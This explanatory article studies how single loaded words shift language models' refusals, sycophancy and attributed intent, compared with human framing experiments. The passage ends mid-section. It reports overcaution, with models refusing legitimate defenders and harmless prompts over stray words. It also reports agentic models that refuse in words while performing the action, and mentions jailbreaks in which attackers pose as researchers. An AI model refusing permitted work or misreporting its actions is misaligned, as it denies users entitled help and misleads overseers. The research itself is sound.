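# How single loaded words change a language model's reading of a whole request

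## What is a loaded word, and when should it change how a request is read?

A loaded word conveys a judgment, an emotion or a political allegiance in addition to what it refers to. A single loaded word in a request can change whether a language model answers, how it interprets the user's intent, and which side of a dispute its answer favours. Psychologists have found similar effects in people, called framing effects, in which people judge the same or nearly the same matter differently depending on how it is worded. Research on models is newer, and much of it concerns refusals.

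Suppose a student guarding a company's network finds an unfamiliar file on a server. She could ask a model, "What does this script do when the server restarts?" or she could replace "script" with "payload", the word security people use for the part of an attack program that does the damage. The file is the same, and the same explanation would help her either way. But if she writes "payload", the model may mistake her for the attacker, treat the explanation as more dangerous, or decline to give it.

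*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 2,390 prompts from a college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the others, although every student was a legitimate user. Unlike the script/payload pair, this comparison uses different prompts, and students probably use "exploit" more often when the task is closer to an attack, so the word may not account for the whole gap. A minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the word or phrase under test, would remove that doubt.

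### Reference and evaluation

The distinction behind the definition comes mainly from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson's *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). He argued that people use words descriptively to record or communicate beliefs, and dynamically to vent a feeling, create a mood or push someone toward an attitude. Whether a use is descriptive or dynamic depends on the speaker's purpose, so you can't look it up in a dictionary. Emotive meaning is a more stable tendency, built up over a word's history of use, to produce feelings in hearers and to result from feelings in speakers.

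Stevenson's example is a man who calls Miss Jones, aged 59, an "old maid". He means no harm, but she concludes that he is inviting the others present to despise her. "Elderly spinster" would have identified her just as well and raised less suspicion. She is wrong about him, but her inference is reasonable. Stevenson thought that the stronger a word's emotive meaning, the less often people use it purely to describe.

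Loading is a matter of degree. On Stevenson's view, almost every word in a natural language has some emotive meaning as well as descriptive meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. "Courageous", for example, describes an act done in spite of fear and also expresses admiration for it. One kind of meaning can also change over time without the other. In 1938 Stevenson described the persuasive definition, which gives a familiar word new descriptive meaning but keeps its emotional force. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, from the French national research centre CNRS, retells his example. One speaker says that a mutual friend lacks culture because his education and literary references are thin, and the other answers that a man of such imagination and originality has far deeper culture than most.

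Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, restates this as a difference between a word's sense and its tone, where tone doesn't affect whether a sentence is true. He places "pro-choice" and "pro-life" near the border of persuasive definition, but considers them no worse than efficient public relations because neither slogan is likely to mislead. That seems right for anyone who knows the dispute. It complicates experiments, though, because swapping one political label for another may change what a question is about as well as its tone.

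### Four kinds of loaded word

Harm words, like "kill", "bomb" and "exploit", name violence, weapons or crime. They are loaded mostly because of what they usually refer to, but that meaning often doesn't apply, as when a programmer kills a process. Emotion words such as "terrified" or "furious" describe the speaker's state and in principle don't change the facts of the question. Partisan labels, including "pro-life", signal a political side.

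Slurs express contempt for a group. Identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim" name a group without contempt, but a model trained on a lot of hostile text containing them may react to them too. Members of the targeted group also reclaim some slurs, using them to express pride or belonging instead of contempt.

The kinds of loaded word need to be separated because each is evidence about something different. A harm word is evidence about the topic, an emotion word about the user's state of mind, a partisan label about the user's politics, and a slur about the user's attitude to a group or membership of it. Often that information is irrelevant to the request. For example, a user's politics don't affect how many abortions took place last year, so the model should give the same figure whichever partisan label the user chooses.

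In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) ranked 71,583 words by how far each pushed the model Qwen3.5-4B toward refusing. Sexual terms and slurs ranked above "bomb", "gun" and "hack".

### Refusal, flattery and charity

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. It learns to refuse in later training, when developers show it sample conversations, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and then adjust it toward the answers that human or automated raters prefer. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, warn that this may align a model's behaviour without aligning its understanding. A sample refusal does not mark which part of the request made it harmful, so the model can learn to associate the other parts with refusal too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts these other parts,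 called refusal triggers, by deleting the openly harmful words from a harmful training request.

The result that users notice is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. The measured rate depends heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refuse at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless questions that sound alarming, and 15.2 to 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject.

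Sycophancy is a form of excessive compliance in which the model shifts its answer toward what the user seems to believe or want to hear. This can happen even when the user doesn't state an opinion outright, because a phrase like "this reckless policy" already contains one.

A charitable reading is the most reasonable and best-intentioned interpretation the text allows. Some refusals openly withhold it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, has a category for replies that present the user's request or underlying intent as wrong. In the competition prompts, students sometimes explained that they were on the defending team or had authorization. Oddly, the models refused 21.8% of those prompts but only 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused prompts without the authorization, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.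 One of their explanations is that attackers often pose as security researchers in jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal training), and that models have learned to treat the claim as suspicious.

Some of the evidence comes from inside the models. A model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a hidden state for each token, which is a list of numbers representing the text up to that token. Researchers can compare the hidden states for two wordings of a request before the model starts to answer. If the hidden states of refused requests differ consistently from those of answered ones, that difference gives a refusal direction. Shifting a hidden state along this direction makes refusal more or less likely.

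### Intent, harm and action

Switching between the student's two wordings could change the intent the model attributes to her, the harm it judges an answer would do, and how it responds. Studies often report only the response and treat it as a measure of all three. "Attributes" and "judges" need not imply anything about a mind, since they can refer to what the model outputs when someone asks it directly about her intent or the likely harm.

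Intent and harm are separate questions even for a human reader. A novelist may want a realistic poisoning without wanting to hurt anyone, and a stalker may ask for directions that are harmless in themselves. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses separate labels for an attempt to cause or obtain harm and for harmful material in the conversation. Only the first applies when a user asks for something harmful and the model refuses, and only the second applies when a user asks something innocent and a retrieved document is harmful. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) has safety classifiers write down the user's goal before they label the prompt harmful or safe, which at least makes the attributed intent visible.

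A model's response to a request doesn't always match its understanding of it. Han and colleagues gave nine models harmful spoken requests with short first-person videos, and separately asked each model what the user intended and whom it might hurt. The models refused 50.2% of the requests they had understood, compared with 24.4% of those they had not. One model refused a request about secretly filming someone but, when asked, judged the request harmless. Another correctly identified the invasion of privacy but still suggested places to hide the camera.

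With harmless requests, a model can internally classify the request as harmless and still refuse it, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports from hidden states. Pushing the hidden states toward refusal made the model refuse, but it generally still answered "No" when asked whether the request could cause harm. A loaded word might likewise trigger a refusal without changing the model's opinion of the user. Refusal counts cannot show whether this happens. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a better design for finding out, because it first collects a harm rating and a refusal prediction, then gives the model the same request in a fresh conversation to see whether it refuses.

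Even "what it does" covers several outcomes. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* distinguishes refusals by a filter on requests, refusals the model writes itself, and blocks by a filter on finished answers. For Anthropic's Opus 5, about half of all refusals came from the filter on requests, so the model had no part in them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that models able to operate software as well as talk could refuse in words while carrying out the action. In the worst cases, this happened with 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

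### The word as evidence

A good reader takes loaded words into account, as the case of Miss Jones shows. People who feel contempt say "old maid" more often than people who don't, so the phrase is some evidence of contempt, even though it misled her about this particular man. Similarly, if malicious users favour a certain word, its appearance in a request should raise suspicion somewhat, and the reader has to judge how much.

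Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose 1 in 100 people who send a certain kind of request is malicious, and malicious askers use the word five times as often as honest ones. Call the honest rate r. Then:

P(malicious | word) = (0.01 × 5r) / (0.01 × 5r + 0.99 × r) = 0.05 / 1.04 ≈ 4.8%

The rate r cancels, so the result depends only on how much more often malicious askers use the word than honest ones, regardless of how common the word is. If 100 of 10,000 askers are malicious, and half of them use the word along with a tenth of the 9,900 honest askers, it appears in 50 malicious requests and 990 honest ones. The probability that an asker who uses the word is malicious is therefore about 4.8%, nearly five times the original 1%, but more than 95% of the people who use it are honest.

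The result depends mostly on the starting rate. If 1 asker in 10 had been malicious, the same word would have raised the chance that the asker was malicious to about 36%. With 1 in 100, malicious askers would have to use the word 99 times as often as honest ones for someone who used it to be equally likely to be either. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for this by counting how often legitimate users are expected to make a request as a factor in whether to refuse it. The calculation also suggests a more forgiving view of the models that distrusted authorized students. Nobody in that competition was malicious, but the models had only the text, which might have come from anyone who writes such messages. Whether a claim of authorization should count against the writer depends on how often honest professionals make it.

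Whether a loaded word should change the response depends on the harm of each possible mistake as well as the probability of malice. Suppose that helping a malicious asker does 50 times as much damage as turning away an honest one. Refusal then makes sense once the chance of malice passes about 2%, so a word that raises it from 1% to 4.8% should change the response from helping to refusing. If the damage is only ten times as great, the threshold is about 9%, and the same word should not change the response. A jump in refusals after one word is changed therefore does not prove that the model is overreacting.

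### When the reaction is too strong

A model's reaction to a word is excessive when it goes beyond what the word supports as evidence. This is hard to measure directly because the "five times as often" in the example is made up and real figures are scarce. A practical alternative is to look for cases where the word should change the reading little or not at all, most clearly when it plays no part in the request.

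Zhang and colleagues inserted a stray harm-related word into harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused only some of the time. In a separate chat, they asked the same model to name the word that had got in by accident, and they kept only the prompts where it reliably identified the word. The word still raised the refusal rate by 31 percentage points at the start of the prompt, 19 in the middle and 33 at the end.

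A companion test found that stray words also increased refusals of harmless prompts, which answers the objection that these prompts deserved refusal anyway and the stray word only pushed the model toward the right answer for a bad reason. The researchers appended the ten words with the strongest effect to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, and refusal rose 37 points more than it did with neutral words. In nearly all of those refusals, the model treated the stray word as part of what the user wanted. It could identify an out-of-place word when asked to look for one, but apparently did not look for one when answering. The problem there seems to be misreading the request more than undue suspicion of the user.

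Words that do play a part are harder to judge. In harmless prompts that models had refused, replacing one ordinary word with a milder synonym cut refusals by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing an inert word changed them by at most 2 points. Much of that drop is probably excessive, but some could be a fair update, because synonyms differ in who uses them, as "old maid" and "elderly spinster" do. This justification doesn't apply when the rest of the request already makes the user's intent clear, as when she names the Python process she wants to kill and the word "kill" adds no information about her intentions.

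There is a neater control for opinions. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party who believes the outcome will occur, and with the user believing it. A model that treats an opinion only as information should shift its estimate equally in the last two cases. For GPT-4o-mini, about four-fifths of the total shift already appeared with the third party. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, almost all of the shift appeared only when the opinion was the user's own. The researchers concede that the control is imperfect, because quoting one outside opinion and no dissent may hint at what the user thinks. Loaded words allow the same comparison, since a user can write "reckless" in her own voice or quote it from somebody else.

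## What do experiments on people show about the power of single words?

Psychologists were comparing minimal pairs long before language models existed. Their experiments show how strongly people react to a single loaded word, which gives a standard for judging whether a model's reaction is unusual. The results are less consistent than they appear in textbooks. Some wording effects in opinion polls have recurred across many surveys, but other researchers had trouble reproducing two famous laboratory findings, one about car crashes and one about crime.

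### "Warm" and "cold"

Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read students a list of traits describing an unnamed person. One group of 90 heard "intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical, cautious". Another group of 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". Everyone then wrote a short sketch of the person and chose the word that fitted better from each pair in a checklist of opposites.

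Of the students who heard "warm", 91% chose "generous" over "ungenerous", while most of those who heard "cold" chose "ungenerous". Judgments of the person's happiness, humour and sociability also reversed. But students judged the cold person about as honest, reliable and serious as the warm one, so the word changed only some of their judgments. Swapping "polite" for "blunt" in the same list had a much weaker effect, though that comparison involved only 45 students.

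Asch concluded that traits alter one another's meaning. In another experiment, he asked students for synonyms of "strong", which came at the end of two different lists. When the list began with "kind", "wise" and "honest", students offered words like "fearless" and "helpful". When it began with "cruel", "shrewd" and "unscrupulous", they offered "ruthless" and "overbearing". The meaning of "warm" also changed. Next to "obedient", "weak" and "shallow", it reminded one student of a dog's affection. A loaded word's strength therefore depends on the words around it, which is a reason for caution about any ranking of words by strength, including the one Zhang and colleagues made for refusals.

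The order of the words also affected students' impressions. A list running from "intelligent" to "envious" gave most students the impression of an able person with some faults. The same words in reverse suggested a troubled person whose faults got in the way of his abilities. But of 24 students who heard both orders, 10 reported no change in their impression.

The warm–cold result has held up, in a reduced form. Nauts and colleagues (2014) repeated the study online with 1,023 people in a preregistered experiment, and scored each written sketch by subtracting its negative words from its positive ones. The average was 3.24 for the warm person and 1.77 for the cold one, and changing "polite" to "blunt" made no detectable difference. However, when participants ranked the traits by importance, 55% put "intelligent" first and only 20% put "warm" first. Many textbooks present Asch's experiment as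 proof that warmth dominates our impressions of people, which he never claimed. Kelley (1950) had earlier tested the effect with a real lecturer, and students who had read a "cold" description of him rated him lower on kindness, sociability and humour, according to JoVE, a science video publisher.

In 1960, the psychologist Julius Wishner proposed a simpler explanation than Asch's. People expect warm people to be generous, but do not expect them to be more honest than cold people. If so, "warm" is just evidence about some traits and not others, and the other words on the list can keep their ordinary meanings.

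### "Smashed" and "hit"

Asch's students had only words to judge from. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, tested whether a word could also affect people's judgments of something they had seen. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked after each how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Nine students got the question with "hit", and four other groups of nine got it with "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" instead. Average estimates ranged from 31.8 mph for "contacted" to 40.8 mph for "smashed".

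The students were poor judges of speed. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' estimates averaged 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one at 40 mph. They had so little idea of the right answer that they may have taken the verb as a hint.

The second experiment tested memory. A new set of 150 students watched one film. A third of them then answered a speed question that used the word "smashed", a third answered the same question with "hit" in its place, and the rest were not asked about speed. A week later, everyone was asked whether they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. Sixteen of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group not asked about speed. Among students who gave similar speed estimates, the "smashed" group still reported glass more often, by about 12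 percentage points on average. Loftus and Palmer thought the students had merged what they saw with information from the question and could no longer separate the two.

Zwaan is preparing a replication in about 20 languages. He reports in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that Loftus told him the students may have heard glass breaking, even though they saw none. That could not explain the difference between the groups, since they all watched the same film. It would make the false memories less surprising, because the students would have had a real sound to build on.

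The speed effect itself is in doubt. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, showed a nine-second crash video to 1,204 people across three studies. Two compared "smashed" with "hit", and the third compared "smashed" with "contacted" to maximize the contrast. None found a reliable overall difference in the speed estimates. The paper also lists three earlier studies that found no effect, and others that found one only in certain settings or age groups. At least one study, cited in *Prototype Effect and the Persuasiveness of Generalizations*, did find the effect, but the studies that did not are larger and more numerous.

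Holmes and colleagues also asked people what each verb would imply about a crash they had not seen. The table compares answers from 400 of their participants with the 1974 estimates.

| Verb | Average estimate for the filmed crashes, 1974 (mph) | Speed the verb implied for an unseen crash, 2024 (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Smashed | 40.8 | 60.9 |
| Collided | 39.3 | 49.8 |
| Bumped | 38.1 | 18.7 |
| Hit | 34.0 | 44.7 |
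| Contacted | 31.8 | 20.7 |

People know that "smashed" implies a faster crash than "hit", but the 2024 participants did not apply that knowledge to a crash they had just watched. "Bumped" implied the lowest speed of any verb in 2024 but produced one of the higher estimates in 1974. Usage may have changed in fifty years, but with nine students per verb, chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

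None of this overturns the misinformation effect, the broader finding that misleading information after an event can distort people's memory of it. *The misinformation effect*, by Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, describes the effect as robust, though its causes remain in dispute. A false statement about what happened is a much stronger intervention than a choice between two verbs.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

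Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, studied how wording affects people's views on policy rather than their memory. They gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison and asked what the city should do. In the first experiment, with 485 students, the report used several phrases to describe crime as either a wild beast or a virus. The second experiment varied only one noun, in the sentence "Crime is a beast/virus ravaging the city of Addison".

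Changing that noun alone was apparently enough to affect what people proposed. Among 253 American adults, 71% of those who read "beast" proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". Most of the others proposed social reforms such as better schools. The gap between the two groups was larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the same research. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 7% of participants picked the metaphor. Most of the others pointed to the crime statistics, which were identical in both versions.

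In a follow-up, participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report without either word. This time the two groups proposed enforcement at about the same rate (64% and 65%). When the metaphor came at the end of the report instead of the beginning, it also had no effect on which aspect of crime people wanted to investigate. Thibodeau and Boroditsky inferred that the metaphor works by shaping how people take in what comes next. Their 2013 paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found an effect even in people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

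Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the one-word version contained more than one relevant word. Phrases such as "defense systems have weakened" and "succumbed to" fit either a virus or an attacking animal, so they could have sustained the metaphor through the rest of the text. Steen and colleagues wrote a version without those phrases and added a neutral control, "Crime is a problem". They also asked some participants for their policy preferences both before and after reading.

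They found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments, with or without the supporting phrases. The first three had about 250 participants each, too few to rule out a small effect, so they ran a fourth with 1,026. On a scale from 0 (two reforms as the top choices) to 2 (two enforcement measures), readers of "beast" averaged 1.05, slightly lower than readers of "virus" (1.09) and "problem" (1.10). Reading about crime had a much clearer effect. In the American experiment that measured opinions twice, the average rose from 0.75 before the text to 1.15 after it, whichever noun the text contained.

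Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They reported that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, so researchers needed new data on which policies people associate with each metaphor. After updating their materials, they found that the metaphors still influenced people's answers.

The two sides also used slightly different tests. Steen and colleagues had participants rank five ready-made policies, as in the 2013 experiments, whereas the striking 2011 result came from an open question. A metaphor may affect which idea occurs to someone first and matter less once they see the alternatives. Even then, the effect would be small and depend on how the researcher asks, making it much weaker than one noun outweighing party loyalty.

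### "Forbid" and "welfare"

The evidence from opinion polls is stronger. In *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), Donald Rugg compared answers from two similar samples of Americans. When asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, 62% said no, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should "forbid" them. Not allowing something is the same in practice as forbidding it, but "forbid" sounds harsher. People without a firm opinion may be reluctant to endorse either allowing or forbidding the speeches, and so answer no to whichever question they are asked.

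An even larger gap appeared in the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults that gives different wordings to randomly chosen groups. From 1984 to 1986, between 20% and 25% of respondents asked about "welfare" said the country was spending too little on it, compared with between 63% and 65% of those asked about "assistance to the poor". Tom Smith described the result in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), and Kenneth Rasinski analysed the same series in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (1989).

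The difference of about 40 points, repeated year after year, is much larger than any in the crash or crime experiments. But it is weaker evidence of a word's emotional force, because "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" do not refer to quite the same thing. "Welfare" suggests particular government programmes, which many Americans associate with waste and with recipients who could be working. "Assistance to the poor" mentions only a purpose and a needy group. Someone who wants more help for the poor but dislikes the existing programmes can answer the two questions differently without contradiction. The same survey found more support for spending on "halting the rising crime rate" than on "law enforcement", but the first wording also includes the claim that crime is rising.

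### Equivalence and emphasis

Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing by whether the facts stay the same. In equivalence framing, two wordings are logically equivalent, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. In emphasis framing, the wordings draw attention to different considerations, as when one speaker discusses immigration in terms of jobs and another in terms of border security. People can reasonably answer differently under emphasis framing because they have different things in mind.

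The standard example of equivalence framing is the disease problem in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

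Both groups faced the same choice, between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average number of survivors. But 72% of the first group preferred the certain option, compared with 22% of the second. The Many Labs project, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2014, repeated the problem in 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people and found the effect again, at about half its original size. It also reproduced the difference between "forbid" and "allow".

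Few loaded words fit the equivalence category as well as "saved" and "die", which can describe the same outcome because a reader can work out either number from the other. No such calculation connects "welfare" with "assistance to the poor", or a beast with a virus. Most experiments on loaded words fall between the two categories, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### "Illegal" and "undocumented" immigrants

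The labels "illegal" and "undocumented" are closer to equivalent, because they normally refer to the same immigrants. Advocates on both sides treat the choice between them as important. Jennifer Merolla, Karthick Ramakrishnan and Chris Haynes tested its effect in *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"* (2013), using survey experiments on three policies for giving immigrants legal status. The label made little difference to people's views. Changing how the question described the policy had more effect, which suggests that advocates may be focusing on the wrong words.

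Milena Djourelova reached a different result in *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2023) by studying a change in news coverage. In April 2013 the Associated Press, a news agency whose stories appear in many local papers, stopped using "illegal immigrant". Readers of papers that relied more on its stories saw a larger change in wording. Djourelova found that people exposed to the change through local media became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies, while their views on other subjects did not shift in the same way.

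The findings are compatible. A respondent in a survey experiment reads the label once, after years of hearing both terms, and probably already has an opinion, whereas a newspaper reader sees the wording repeatedly over months without anyone drawing attention to it. Djourelova's study is closer to how people usually come across political language, but it is also more open to other explanations. Nobody assigned readers to newspapers at random, and papers that rely heavily on agency copy may differ from the rest in ways that are hard to measure.

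### Why wording changes judgments

The oldest explanation is association, in which a word brings to mind related ideas that influence judgment whether or not they are relevant. *Prototype Effect and the Persuasiveness of Generalizations* explains the crash experiment this way, arguing that "smashed" puts the accident into a category and people substitute the typical speed of a smash for the speed they saw. The synonym test in the crime research counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since thinking about beasts beforehand had no effect on its own. But the test is not strong evidence, because the metaphor effect it was meant to explain is in dispute.

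Presupposition is a more specific mechanism, in which a question takes a claim for granted while asking about something else. Loftus asked witnesses how fast a white car was going "when it ran the stop sign", which assumes that it did. "When they smashed into each other" similarly implies a violent collision, and a witness who trusts the questioner may treat this as information. That is reasonable if the questioner has seen the police report, but not if they are guessing.

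Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie extended this reasoning to wordings that presuppose nothing false and are logically equivalent. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), they argued that two such descriptions can still carry different information, because speakers do not choose between them at random. A glass at the halfway mark is both half full and half empty. But people more often call it "half full" if it was empty before, and "half empty" if it was full. In symbols:

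P("half full" | the glass was empty before) > P("half full" | the glass was full before)

A listener who hears "half full" can therefore infer something about the glass's history from the speaker's choice of phrase, even though neither phrase states it. The earlier example of malicious and honest users relies on the same reasoning, but there the inference is about the user's intent.

In a study that Holmes and colleagues describe, people rated a professional basketball player as more valuable when they read that he "makes 60%" of his free throws than when they read that he "misses 40%". The two statistics are identical, but a speaker who mentions the shots a player makes is probably suggesting that he is better than average. The wording did not affect people who knew the league well and could judge 60% for themselves.

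On this view, many participants in framing experiments respond sensibly to a cue that usually means something. The experimenter picked the wording at random, so it meant nothing in the laboratory, but the participants couldn't know that. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a long review of the field, similarly treats framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

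The argument shows that responding to a frame can be rational, but not that people respond by the right amount. A 50-point swing in the disease problem seems large for a response to a speaker's choice of verb. The argument also depends on why the speaker chose the word. When a campaigner writes "illegal", the word most clearly reveals the campaigner's own opinion, which is evidence about immigration only if the campaigner is well informed and arguing in good faith. A reader who changes her view of the policy because of that label has probably drawn the wrong inference.

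"Girls are as good as boys at math" makes boys the standard, and it can lead readers to conclude that boys are naturally better, even though it sounds like a statement of equality. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) were the first to test directly whether this happens because readers pick up an implied message. In their summary of the research, people who are more sensitive to that implication show stronger framing effects.

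In the crash studies, people who saw only a modest difference between "smashed" and "contacted" were more likely to give higher estimates after "smashed" than people who saw a large difference. The reverse would be expected if people were treating the verb as information. Holmes and colleagues had anticipated that people might dismiss a verb as wrong if it was much too strong for what they had seen. People who had written longer descriptions of the crash were also less affected by the verb. Both results come from exploratory analyses, but the second fits the basketball finding, since in each case the wording mattered most to people who knew or remembered least about what they were judging.

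## How can the effect of one word on a model be measured?

Language models are in one respect easier to experiment on than people, because a researcher can send a model both versions of a request many times in separate conversations, and nothing carries over between them. Asch needed separate groups for "warm" and "cold" because a student who had heard one list could not forget it before hearing the other. The main difficulty with models is writing the second version, since almost any edit changes more than the one thing being tested.

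### Inserting and replacing words

The simplest design is to insert a word that has no role in the request, as Zhang and colleagues did with their stray harm words. They chose prompts that the model refused at most 80% of the time, because the refusal rate can't rise for a prompt the model always refuses. The request stays the same, so no paraphrase could have made it more dangerous. But people rarely add an unrelated word like "bomb" to the end of a question, and a refusal could reflect a general failure to ignore stray text as well as a reaction to that word.

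Replacing a word in the prompt is closer to ordinary use. For each harmless prompt that a model had refused, Zhang and colleagues deleted words one at a time to find the one that pushed the model's hidden state furthest toward refusal. A second model then suggested synonyms not associated with harm, and the researchers replaced the word with one of them.

This design's weakness is that few synonyms are exact. The researchers used GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the drafting, to check whether each edited prompt still made the same request. 61% of the replacements passed, compared with 86% of the replacements of inert words (words with almost no influence on refusal). When Claude Haiku 5.5 did the check, 79% and 97% passed.

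Refusals fell by between 3 and 28 points, depending on the model, across all the pairs, but by between 2 and 16 points across only the pairs that GPT-6 Luna had accepted. Some of the original effect therefore probably came from changes to the request. However, the accepted pairs may also be those where the tone changed least, in which case the smaller figures understate the effect of the word.

### Safe and unsafe requests with the same vocabulary

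A third design keeps the loaded word and changes what surrounds it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with a second, harmless meaning ("a can of coke") or a figure of speech ("killing time"). Others have a harmless target (gutting a fish) or setting (building a weapon in Minecraft). The remaining types cover definitions, historical events, private details of public or fictional figures, and two kinds of nonsensical discrimination, such as asking why white grapes should not have children.

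XSTest also includes 200 unsafe questions, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Without them, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. A model that helps with the process but refuses to help with the murder must be using the context. If it refuses both, the word "kill" is a likely cause, but XSTest cannot confirm this because it has no version of the safe question without the word. For some types of question, no single word is a likely cause. GPT-4 refused about half of the questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number, and there the topic seems a better explanation.

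Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harder ones in bulk. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. After duplicates were removed, it rewrote each remaining prompt as five versions meant to be harmless but likely to provoke a refusal. Three other models then voted out the unsafe versions, leaving 80,000 prompts.

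In a test against expert labels, the voting models let through 16% of harmful prompts and wrongly rejected 4% of safe ones. If 100 of every 1,000 rewritten prompts were harmful, which Cui and colleagues consider an overestimate, the harmful share of the finished set would be:

(100 × 0.16) / (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) = 16 / 880 ≈ 1.8%

That share is small, but it is probably larger in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Models are more likely to refuse prompts that really are harmful. Selecting prompts this way also inflates the refusal rates. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset.

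OR-Bench cannot isolate the effect of a word, because its prompts have no counterparts that differ by a single word. It is more useful as a source of prompts to edit, and Zhang and colleagues took their refused prompts from its hard subset. But some prompts selected for being refused may have been refused by chance, so the refusal rate could fall on a second run even if nobody edits them. Researchers therefore need to collect new answers to the original prompts alongside the answers to the edited ones.

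### Separating the word from the edit

Suppose a model refuses 20% of a set of harmless prompts. With the neutral word "garden" added to the end, it refuses 24%, and with "bomb" in the same place, 38%. "Bomb" seems to add 18 points, but 4 of those come from adding any word at all. The effect of the load is:

38% − 24% = 14 percentage points

The neutral word should be about as long as the loaded one and go in the same place. Even then, it may have some effect of its own. When Zhang and colleagues tested neutral partners for ten words with especially strong effects, refusal stayed at 2% or less with nine of the partners but reached 9% with "watercolor". Using many pairs of words reduces the effect of one bad choice. In a replacement experiment, swapping an inert word for a synonym serves the same purpose as adding "garden".

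Each prompt also has to be run several times, because models usually choose their words partly at random and may help once and refuse the next time. If a model refuses a prompt 20% of the time, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) that exactly one of two answers will be a refusal, even with no change in wording. One refusal after one edit is very weak evidence that the edit caused it. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to each version of most prompts.

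Researchers should then subtract each prompt's refusal rate under the neutral word from its rate under the loaded word. This paired comparison removes the large differences between prompts, which would otherwise hide a modest effect. To see how much the average difference depends on the choice of prompts, researchers often use a bootstrap. They draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average, repeating the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages gives an interval. An interval from 9 to 19 points around the 14 in the example would be good evidence of an effect, while one from −3 to 31 would not.

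### How much meaningless text can do

The neutral control often matters more than in the invented example. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five open models pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as to argue only that remote work raises productivity and to argue only that it lowers it. They put a short phrase expressing urgency, authority or something similar before the second instruction, for example "In crisis mode - need help right now with". They tested 400 of these phrases with 50 pairs of instructions, in both orders. Another model then classified each answer by which instruction it followed.

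When instructions conflict, an urgent phrase can change which one the model follows. A model nearly always follows a single harmless instruction, so urgency could hardly increase compliance. If the instructions were harmful, refusal training would also affect the result.

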